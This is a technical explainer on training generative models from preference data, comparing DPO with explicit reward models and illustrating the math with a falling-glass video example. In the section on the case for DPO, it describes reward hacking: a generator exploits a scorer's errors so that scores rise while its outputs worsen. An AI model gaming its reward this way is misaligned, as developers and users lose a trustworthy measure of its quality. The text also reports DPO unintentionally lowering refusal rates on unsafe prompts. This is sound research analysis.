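# Direct preference optimisation and explicit reward models for training generative models

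## Two ways to train a generative model on preferences

A generative model produces text, images or video, usually from a written prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing material, then adjust it in a shorter stage towards outputs that people judge to be better. The data for this later stage are mostly comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, picks one of two outputs for the same prompt. Two families of methods train on these choices. One trains a separate network, an explicit reward model, to score outputs, and then trains the generative model to produce outputs that score well. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generative model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

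Suppose a video model makes two clips for the prompt "a glass falls from a table onto a stone floor". In one, the glass breaks, although a few shards hang in the air too long. In the other, the glass sinks a little way into the floor and stays whole. An annotator marks the breaking clip as better, so the two clips form a preference pair with the breaking clip as winner and the sinking clip as loser. A developer who wants physically plausible video can use many such pairs to train a scorer, then run it on thousands of clips that no annotator has watched. Or the developer can train the video model directly on the pairs, in this case shifting its probabilities towards the breaking clip and away from the sinking one.

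### From choices to scores

Both routes rest on the same assumption about how scores relate to choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each output a score and makes the chance of choosing one output over another depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winner, $y_l$ the loser, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal scores predict an even split between annotators. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% of them will choose the higher-scoring output, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 101 and 100 give the same prediction as 1 and 0.

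To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a trained language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the pairs by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each training step raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's. The change is large if the scorer currently ranks the pair wrongly and very small if it already ranks the pair correctly with confidence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising this loss amounts to matching the predicted win probabilities to the shares of annotators who chose each output.

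### Training against a score

With a scorer in hand, the obvious plan is to push the generative model towards high scores. The trouble is that the scorer is reliable only on outputs resembling those it learned from, so developers also penalise drift from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

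where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. The expectation runs over outputs from the model in training. The KL divergence measures drift: it is the average, over those same outputs, of the log of how much more probable the trained model makes them than the reference model does. Beta sets the price of that drift. A small beta lets the model chase high scores far from where it began, at a cost in variety and with more room to exploit the scorer's mistakes. A large beta keeps it close to home and limits what it can gain.

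Reinforcement learning is the standard way to pursue this objective. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each generation step turned out than expected. A step is a token (roughly a word fragment) in a language model, and one round of noise removal in an image or video model. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each step accordingly, clipping the change so that one batch cannot move the model far. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, reports that this form of training is relatively uncommon for video. Each video usually receives a single score, which the optimiser has to use to assign credit across many intermediate steps.

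Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the estimate of the expected score with a group average. The model makes several clips of the falling glass, a scorer rates them, and each clip's advantage is its score minus the group's mean. If four clips score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6, so training reinforces the clip at 0.9, leaves the clip at 0.6 alone and discourages the other two. Many implementations also divide by the spread of the scores. The scorer may be a learned reward model or a rule that a program can check. Flow models, which many current image and video systems use, normally generate deterministically from their starting noise, so GRPO adds randomness during sampling to let them explore different outputs (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *SoliReward*).

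If the scorer is a neural network, image and video developers can also use its score directly as the training loss, without reinforcement learning. They compute how the score would change with every pixel and pass that gradient back into the generator. This method is called reward feedback learning.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and asked what its exact solution looks like. For any score $r$, the best possible model is

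$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal model's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose the reference model makes only two clips for the glass prompt, the breaking clip with probability 0.2 and the sinking clip with probability 0.8. If their scores are 1 and 0 and beta is 0.5, the breaking clip's weight becomes $0.2\times e^{2}\approx1.48$, the sinking clip's stays at 0.8, and $Z$ is their sum, 2.28. The optimal model then shows the glass breaking 65% of the time. If beta were 1, it would do so 40% of the time.

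Nobody can use this formula directly on a real model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible output. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both outputs in a pair. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. For the same reason, the model leaves the level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. The rest of the score is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the model's probability for an output and the reference model's. In the toy case, the implicit rewards are about 0.59 and −0.41, while the original scores were 1 and 0. The gap is 1 in both cases.

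Putting the implicit reward, written $s_\theta$ for the model in training, into the reward model's own loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. Each step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a language model could degenerate. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the change of variables loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a model whose implicit reward predicts the same choices and has the same optimal policy. In their experiments on language models of up to 6 billion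 parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### The same loss for images and video

DPO needs the probability of an output. For a language model, this is easy to compute as the product of the token probabilities. The usual image and video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. A great many denoising paths can end in the same output, and computing its probability would mean summing over all of them, which takes too much computation to be practical.

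A diffusion model does provide a denoising error. In training, the developer mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a clean image or clip $y$ to get a corrupted version $y_t$, and the network predicts the noise from $y_t$. The error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. Loosely speaking, a low error on an image or clip means that the model assigns it a high probability.

Wallace and colleagues built Diffusion-DPO on that link in 2023. They moved the whole derivation from finished images to complete denoising paths, so that the implicit reward became a log-ratio of path probabilities, with the normalising term cancelling as before. A path's log-ratio is a sum over its $T$ steps. Instead of computing the whole sum, the method draws one step at random and multiplies by $T$, which gives an upper bound on the intended loss. Because each step is a Gaussian distribution, its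 log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors. In the form that Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, reproduce, with the symbols adapted to those above, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[\,(e_\theta^w-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\,\big]\Big),\qquad e_\theta=\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t)\big\|^2$$

where $e_\theta^w$ is the trained model's error on the noised winner, $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w$ is the reference model's error on the same noised winner, the superscript $l$ marks the loser, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that developers usually hold constant. Say the reference model's error is 0.50 on both clips of the glass. If training brings the error on the breaking clip down to 0.48 and lets the error on the sinking clip rise to 0.51, the square bracket equals −0.03 and the loss falls. It would fall by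 the same amount if the errors rose to 0.52 and 0.55, since only the difference enters. For flow models, which predict a velocity from noise towards data where a diffusion model predicts noise, the same construction with velocity errors goes by the name Flow-DPO.

This derivation includes an approximation that language models do not need. The exact loss requires the denoising paths by which the model itself would have produced the winner and the loser. Those paths are intractable, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes copies of the two clips with random noise added. In *Inversion-DPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard this substitution as a source of large estimation errors and instead recover the paths by running a deterministic sampler in reverse. When DPO performs poorly on images or video, the cause may therefore be this approximation of likelihood rather than learning from pairs.

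### The case for an explicit reward model

People who prefer a separate reward model tend to give several reasons at once, including that it supplies an absolute scale, resists confounds, and gives denser feedback. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

**Absolute scale.** The annotator's preference for the breaking clip did not mean the clip was good, and its shards hung in the air. Video researchers run into this problem constantly. *PhyGDPO* (2025) objects that ordinary DPO uses a generated video as the winner even though generated video has limited physical realism. In the data behind *Reg-DPO* (2025), only 10.9% of pairs had both a clear contrast and a good winner. Cheng and colleagues show three clips from one prompt in which limbs interact so badly that annotators struggle to pick a winner. A score could in principle record that every clip fails. However, all three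 papers keep DPO and use real footage as the winner, because it certainly obeys physics. This creates a new risk of confounding, since real footage differs from generated footage in many ways besides physical realism.

Whether a reward model supplies an absolute scale depends on what "calibrated" means, and people use the word in three senses. In the weakest sense, scores are calibrated if they match how often annotators choose each clip in a pair. If the scores imply a 73% preference for the breaking clip, about 73% of annotators should prefer it. Reward-model training aims for this match, and so does DPO, which fits its implicit reward with the same loss.

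A more demanding sense requires scores to be comparable across prompts, so that a score of 2 for a falling glass stands for the same quality as a score of 2 for a dancing couple. Training on pairs that share a prompt does nothing to ensure this, because adding 5 to every score for the glass prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Lian and colleagues address the problem by pairing videos from different prompts.

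The strongest sense is a fixed score above which a clip is acceptable. This requires annotators to judge clips one at a time. Lian and colleagues had them mark each of 250,000 training videos as pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match to the prompt. They then trained the scorer to rank every pass above every fail and to give passes similar scores. In a check with five annotators, raw agreement was 77% on pass-or-fail labels and 55% on comparisons, and measures that correct for chance also showed higher agreement on pass-or-fail labels. The loss still contains only differences between scores, so the passing mark isn't known in advance. The developer has to find it by looking at where the scores of passing and failing clips separate.

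An ordinary reward model, then, may be calibrated in the weakest sense only. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, make the point about image scorers: a Bradley-Terry score often fails to measure how good a sample is, even when it predicts human choices accurately. They replace the raw score with an expected win rate. For each prompt they generate $N$ images with the starting model and give image $i$ the value

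$$R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x,y_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

This puts different scorers on one range from 0 to 1. The measure is still relative, because an image can reach 0.9 by beating poor ones. Some algorithms don't need an absolute level. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's mean, so adding 10 to every score for the glass prompt would leave its updates unchanged. Li and colleagues cite this reduced sensitivity to score calibration as one of GRPO's advantages for video.

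**Resistance to confounds.** If the breaking clip also had warmer light and a slower camera, the label would not record whether the annotator responded to the breaking, the light or the camera, and DPO would raise the probability of the whole clip. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) warns that, for images, the DPO loss may degrade a dimension on which the overall winner is worse than the loser. The problem can be very common in video, where a clip can avoid physical errors by leaving out the event in the prompt, such as a glass falling. According to *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026), the physically better video does not match its prompt in over half of the pairs that the usual physical comparison produces.

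The proposed remedy is to score qualities separately. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a report on a video model intended for robotics, holds that coarse overall rewards do not effectively penalise frozen scenes, hallucinated events and implausible physics. Its developers use six reward models, for visual quality, match to the text, amount of motion, coherence of motion, human movement and physical plausibility. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its video model, describes three reward models. But its annotators also had to choose the best and worst clips on one dimension while making sure that the best was not inferior on the others. That precaution concerns data collection, so it would help DPO just as much. A reward model fitted to the pairs with warm light can also learn to favour warm light. Lian and colleagues describe this failure,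 in which a scorer gives very high rewards to passing clips that share some shortcut feature and the generator converges on that feature. Separate scores give reason to expect less confounding, provided that the labels behind each score are clean.

A scorer could give denser feedback than a single label for two whole clips, which carries very little information. "Dense" has three meanings, each with different requirements.

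A trained reward model can score new clips for as long as the developer can pay for the computing, so training can use feedback on the generative model's outputs as the model changes. Offline DPO uses only a fixed set of preference pairs.

One way to train a generator with an explicit reward model is to backpropagate the reward model's score into the generator. The gradient indicates how to change each pixel of every frame to improve the score, whereas the score alone is a single number. *Seedance 1.0* directly maximises the combined output of its reward models in this way, and reports that the method was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO and GRPO. The method requires a differentiable reward model, and Lee and colleagues judge that it takes too much computing power to be practical when the reward model is itself a large model.

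It can also mean feedback on parts of an output, such as the half-second in which the shards hang in the air. A reward model does not provide this automatically. The standard set-up applies one final score equally to all denoising steps, though Li and colleagues describe recent work that estimates each step's contribution separately. Feedback on parts is also possible without a reward model. *DenseDPO* (2025) collects labels for short segments of a video and trains on them with a form of DPO.

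### The case for DPO

One argument for DPO over an explicit reward model is that a reward model is hard to build. Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, consider a comprehensive reward model for video exceptionally difficult to develop, because video has many dimensions and changes over time. The full reward-model pipeline also takes more compute and memory. Developers have to train and hold several large models, and online reinforcement learning needs new samples from the current model at every update. Video generators work in a compressed representation, so if the scorer needs pixels, developers must also decode each clip first. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, adopts DPO for its simplicity, efficiency and stability. *D2PO* (2026), which tunes the sampling procedure of diffusion models, also builds on DPO and notes that it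 removes the need for an explicit reward model. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) calls DPO the dominant framework for aligning video generation with human preferences.

A generator trained against a scorer will learn to exploit the scorer's errors if doing so raises its score. The result is reward over-optimisation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking: the score stays high or rises while people see the videos getting worse. Cheng and colleagues give this as a main reason for doing without a reward model. They add that scorers which combine several criteria into a weighted sum can lose the ability to judge a particular one, in their case complex human motion. Their method uses real videos as winners and the model's own clips as losers, so it has no external score to exploit. DPO is still vulnerable to errors in its data, as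 the pairs with warm light show, but it removes the loop in which the generator keeps producing new outputs and the scorer keeps rewarding the wrong ones.

Many DPO projects use a reward model to make the preference pairs. VideoDPO, one of the methods that Li and colleagues review, generates several videos for each prompt, ranks them with an automatic score for visual quality and match to the prompt, turns the ranking into winners and losers, and gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in score. Any fault in that scorer carries over into the pairs. Choosing between DPO and a reward model therefore involves several choices: who or what judges the outputs, whether the generator receives the judgement as a number or only as a winner and a loser, and whether training uses a fixed set of outputs or fresh ones. If two training runs differ in all of these, comparing them cannot show which choice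 improved the output.

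## Theory: what a preference pair leaves undetermined

For a given preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so quite different models can have the same loss. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives each of the two falling-glass clips a probability of 0.010. (Whole clips have vastly smaller probabilities, but only ratios matter here.) The table shows two models that training might produce.

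| | Winner (glass breaks) | Loser (glass sinks) | All other clips | Implicit rewards | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.970 | 0.069 and 0 | 0.069 | 0.659 |
| Model B | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 | −0.161 and −0.230 | 0.069 | 0.659 |

Model A makes the breaking clip twice as likely and leaves the probability of the sinking clip unchanged. Model B makes the breaking clip one-fifth as likely and the sinking clip one-tenth as likely. Both models double the probability of the breaking clip, which is the preferred one, relative to the sinking clip, so the loss is the same for both.

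Whether B is worse depends on the other clips, which together gained 0.017 in probability. B is an improvement if they show a glass shattering convincingly, because the winner had shards hanging in the air and was not very good, but a failure if they show the glass melting. If, for simplicity, we give all the other clips the same score, we can use the formula for the optimal model to find when each model is best. A is optimal if the winner scores 0.07 above the other clips and B is optimal if it scores 0.16 below them, but we can't tell from the preference pair which is true.

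### When training makes the winner rarer

Models like B occur in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the winners falls along with the preference loss during training. They call the displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

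Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, to which the model had to agree or disagree in one token. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred tokens, then ran DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" picked up probability, so little was lost. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and forms of "Yes" gained. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.)

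*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier researchers attributed the effect to the initial fine-tuning, limited model capacity or the presence of many training examples. The effect also occurs with a single prompt and one-token answers, which rules out most of these explanations, and it appeared without the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues trace it to how a language model represents tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and computes each candidate token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) as the inner product of the hidden state with a vector belonging to that token. DPO moves the hidden state along the winning token's vector minus the losing token's, so any component the two vectors share cancels.

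An invented example in two dimensions shows the consequence. The first number stands for negation and the second for emphasis, and the vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for "No", (1.2, 1.0) for "Never" and (−1.0, 0.2) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the winner's vector minus the loser's is (−0.2, −0.8), which points away from emphasis and slightly away from negation. Moving the hidden state by that amount changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −0.36, −1.04 and +0.04. If their probabilities were 50%, 10% and 40%, they become 44%, 4% and 52%. "No" goes from five times as likely as "Never" to about ten times, as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes the most likely answer.

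For longer responses, the same analysis yields a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the winner's sum. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points along the ranking and trained on each group separately. The winners' probability rose in the groups with low CHES and fell further the higher a group's CHES was. The number of edits separating the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the falls. Displacement therefore depends heavily on the training pairs, and DPO doesn't always cause it.

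The most worrying result is that DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to every unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. DPO then cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss term on the winning responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

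Displacement is often harmless, and Razin and colleagues cite DPO's record of improving general instruction following as evidence. It is riskier in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct and probability that moves away from them will probably go to a wrong one. The same may be true of physics prompts for video models, since few clips of a falling glass obey physics. Two clips from the same generator and prompt can also be as similar as two refusals.

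There are alternatives to discarding the troublesome pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart but uses them for supervised fine-tuning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of how far the model moves from the reference model.

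Some reports of displacement describe a milder effect than a winner falling below its starting probability. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports that standard DPO ended with implicit rewards of about +2 for winners and −25 for losers, so most of the gap came from making the losers less probable. An implicit reward of zero means that a response is as probable as it was under the reference model. At +2, the winners were therefore still more probable than at the start of training, though less probable than at an earlier peak.

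### The same problem in image models

In a diffusion model, displacement appears as a rising denoising error on the winner. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked this error for both the winner and the loser while training the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Both errors tended to rise while the gap between them widened as intended, and the generated images could deteriorate. *PrefPI* (2026) describes the same weakness and limits it by capping the loser's contribution to the loss.

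Fu and colleagues also worked out when one training step harms the winner. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the model's parameters. DPO steps against $g_w$ and along $g_l$. If a factor $\lambda$ scales the loser's part, a small step leaves the winner's error no higher provided that

$$\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\, g_w\cdot g_l\;\ge\;0$$

Two gradients of equal length satisfy this condition at $\lambda=1$, whatever their directions. It can fail there only if the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's and points in a similar direction. If the loser's gradient is twice as long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the step is safe only when $\lambda$ is 0.56 or below. The problem can also worsen over successive steps. At the network's output, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the prediction error, so each step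 that raises the loser's error tends to lengthen its gradient for the next one.

Diffusion-SDPO shrinks the loser's gradient to keep within this limit. Computing the full gradients would take a lot of computation, so it uses the gradients at the network's output and adds a safety margin. The guarantee is therefore approximate. Fu and colleagues report that the method improved automatic scores for preference, aesthetics and match to the prompt on three image models.

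### Video: very small and very large margins

Xu and colleagues extended the analysis to video. They examined how one gradient step on a pair changes the model's probability for any other clip, and found problems when the reward margin, the gap between the winner's and loser's implicit rewards, is very small or very large.

When the margin is very small, the step changes the probabilities of the two clips by nearly the same amount. DPO's gradient is large on such a pair because the model has not yet separated the clips, and lowering the loser's probability lowers the winner's too. When the margin is very large, the gradient nearly vanishes and the winner's probability stops rising. Xu and colleagues also count this stagnation as displacement, but it would not meet Razin and colleagues' definition because the winner's probability need not fall.

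They also suggest that the loss responds more strongly to the loser's probability than to the winner's once the winner is ahead. In model A above, the loss is twice as sensitive to a change in the loser's ratio to the reference as to an equal change in the winner's. But the gradient reaches the network through log-probabilities, and on that scale the two sensitivities are equal and opposite, which weakens this argument. The similarity between the clips must therefore explain most of the effect.

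Their method, Policy-Guided DPO (PG-DPO), adds a weight for each problem. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios of the winner and loser to the reference model, and $T$ for the number of denoising steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\Big[\gamma\,\log\sigma\big(\beta T(\rho_w-\alpha\rho_l)\big)+(1-\gamma)\,\rho_w\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ reduces how strongly training lowers the loser's probability when the margin is small. As the margin grows, the weight $\gamma$ falls and training shifts towards the second term, which directly raises the winner's probability. Xu and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as close to 1 for small margins, but their formulas give 0.5 for both weights at a margin of zero. The winner-only term therefore has a large weight even for the most ambiguous pairs.

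They generated four videos per prompt and used VideoAlign, a learned video scorer, to select the best and worst, which gave 3,000 training pairs. They compared PG-DPO with VideoDPO and with supervised fine-tuning on the best videos alone. The table gives VideoAlign scores for two generators, the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 and the older VideoCrafter2.

| Generator | Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to text |
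|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | None | 0.160 | 0.828 | 0.459 |
| Wan 2.1 | Supervised, winners only | 0.260 | 0.877 | 0.552 |
| Wan 2.1 | VideoDPO | 0.212 | 0.855 | 0.483 |
| Wan 2.1 | PG-DPO | 0.294 | 1.023 | 0.627 |
| VideoCrafter2 | None | −0.172 | 0.503 | 0.138 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Supervised, winners only | −0.812 | 0.097 | 0.446 |
| VideoCrafter2 | VideoDPO | −0.035 | 0.703 | 0.156 |
| VideoCrafter2 | PG-DPO | −0.001 | 0.995 | 0.524 |

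PG-DPO performs best throughout. On Wan 2.1, most of the gain in motion comes from weakening the penalty on the losing video, and most of the gain in visual quality and match to the text comes from the winner-only term. Dropping the losing videos altogether is risky, since it beat VideoDPO on Wan 2.1 but badly damaged VideoCrafter2's visual quality and motion.

VideoAlign selected the training pairs, so high VideoAlign scores partly show that the generator learned this scorer's preferences. PG-DPO also did better on other automatic measures and in a study with 30 participants.

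The evidence on displacement itself is more direct. On VideoCrafter2, the probabilities of both winners and losers fell under VideoDPO, whereas the winners' probabilities rose under PG-DPO. Xu and colleagues also estimated how each method's update affected the winner's probability at every step. PG-DPO's effect was more favourable than VideoDPO's in 81.7% of steps on Wan 2.1 and 76.9% on VideoCrafter2, but a step could count in PG-DPO's favour merely because it lowered the winner's probability less.

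### A reward model starts with the same gap

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, that a Bradley-Terry reward model depends only on differences between rewards. Its scores therefore lack the definite level that advocates of reward models contrast with DPO's relative likelihoods.

The missing level does not affect training. In the earlier toy case, with scores of 1 and 0 and a beta of 0.5, the optimal model showed the glass breaking 65% of the time. If the scores change to 101 and 100, both clips' weights grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor, so the result is still 65%. Adding the same constant to every score raises the expected score of every possible model equally, so it cannot change which model is best.

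Models A and B differ in how much probability they give the pair relative to the other clips for the same prompt. Fitting a reward model to that one pair would not settle this either. But a reward model trained on many pairs can score any clip, including the one with the melting glass. When developers train the generator against it, they sample new clips, score them and measure drift on them. If probability shifts towards melting glass, such clips start to appear among the samples, and a decent reward model gives them lower scores. Offline DPO does not sample and score new clips during training, so where the probability that leaves the pair goes depends on how the network generalises.

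Reward-based training has an advantage here because it scores new outputs, but only as long as the reward model scores them correctly. If the reward model wrongly scores melting glass above the winner, training to maximise that score will push the model towards something like model B.

### What an absolute level is good for

Some tasks outside the training objective need a fixed level. A developer who filters clips before showing them to users or reusing them as training data has to know whether the best of four is acceptable. Any other threshold also needs a fixed level, such as a rule to discard pairs whose winner is poor. To find which prompts the generator handles worst, the developer needs a level that is shared across prompts.

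Whether combining several goals requires an absolute level depends on the rule used. Suppose one clip scores 2 for physics and 0 for motion, and another scores 1 and 3. With equal weights, the totals are 2 and 4. Adding 10 to both physics scores gives 12 and 14, so the second clip still leads by 2. A weighted sum can therefore compare clips for the same prompt without an absolute level, but the physics and motion scores need comparable units. Bradley-Terry training fixes each unit according to how far annotators agree about that quality, which does not determine how much the quality should count. A rule like "as much motion as possible among clips with acceptable physics" does require an absolute level, because someone has to choose the lowest acceptable physics score.

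DPO's implicit reward has a natural zero, where the trained model gives an output the same probability as the reference model does. That zero is unsuitable for these jobs because an excellent clip that the reference model already produced often can score zero, and so can a terrible one whose probability training didn't change.

The level of the scores has to come from the data. It can come from ratings of single clips, such as Lian and colleagues' pass-or-fail labels, or from verifiable scores when a program can check the result, for example whether a sign in an image carries the exact words in the prompt. A plain tie only indicates that two scores are close, but annotators who can choose between "both good" and "both bad" also give information about the level. Both direct preference optimisation and explicit reward models can use such data. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Raheja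 and Pochhi group with the direct methods, trains on single outputs labelled "good" or "bad" and needs neither pairs nor a reward model.

### The claim of conditional equivalence

DPO is appealing because of a proof that it optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means fitting a reward model and then training against it with the KL penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that the two are equivalent only under a condition that real data often violate.

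Their argument uses the log-ratio $\delta$, the log of the winner's probability divided by the loser's. A positive $\delta$ means that the model is more likely to produce the winner. The formula for the optimal model gives

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model's log-ratio of winner to loser is −5, it makes the loser about 148 times as probable. With a reward difference of 0.3 and a beta of 0.1, the optimal log-ratio is −5 + 0.3/0.1 = −2. The winner's odds have improved twentyfold, but the loser is still about seven times as probable. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO optimises the model's advantage over the reference model, so the trained model can still favour the loser. They find that the optimum does so in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a common dataset.

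The argument is useful in showing that a falling DPO loss does not mean the model has come to prefer the winners. But −2 is the optimum of the reward-based objective, so a developer who trained a perfect reward model and optimised perfectly against it would end up there too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call it the correct trade-off between reward and drift. The result comes from combining a strong penalty with a poor reference model, and replacing DPO with a reward model would not change it.

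The claim that the two methods then diverge is harder to defend. DPO's derivation replaces the reward difference with $\beta(\delta^*-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In the example this is 0.1 × (−2 + 5) = 0.3, the correct value, even though $\delta^*$ is negative. The authors concede that the substitution holds whatever the sign of $\delta^*$. Their remaining argument is that the DPO loss always falls as $\delta$ rises, so DPO pushes $\delta$ towards infinity while RLHF stops at −2.

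This is true if every pair has a single label and annotators always choose the winner. But a reward difference of 0.3 means that only 57% of annotators choose the winner. With labels in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of 0.3, which again puts $\delta$ at −2. With only one label, DPO does push the gap towards infinity, but so does fitting a reward model to the same label. Both happen whether or not the reference model gives the loser a higher probability.

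The formal proof has the same flaw. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues take the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from the loser to the winner, and show that the DPO loss falls. No step uses the assumption that the condition fails, so if the proof were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF differ on every dataset, which contradicts the other half of their theorem.

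They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct a pair that the reference model gets badly wrong. The size of the gradient depends on the factor $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, where $\delta_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the model in training. Training starts from the reference model, so the factor starts at 0.5, however negative $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is. In the example, it falls only to 0.43 when $\delta_\theta$ reaches −2 and to 0.38 at zero. The factor falls much further for extreme pairs. The log-ratios in their dataset have a standard deviation of about 47, and a pair that starts at −47 would have a factor of about 0.009 by the time it reached zero.

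That spread also casts doubt on the 45.5%. The average correction from the reward is only 0.20, so the figure mostly counts pairs in which the reference model gave the loser a higher probability. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below one, so a good long answer will often be less probable than a bad short one. It isn't obvious that a well-trained model should reverse that order.

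### The constrained method and its results

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for a high $\delta$ to the RLHF objective. After some approximation, the result is the DPO loss with an extra margin that the winner has to clear:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\tfrac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\right)$$

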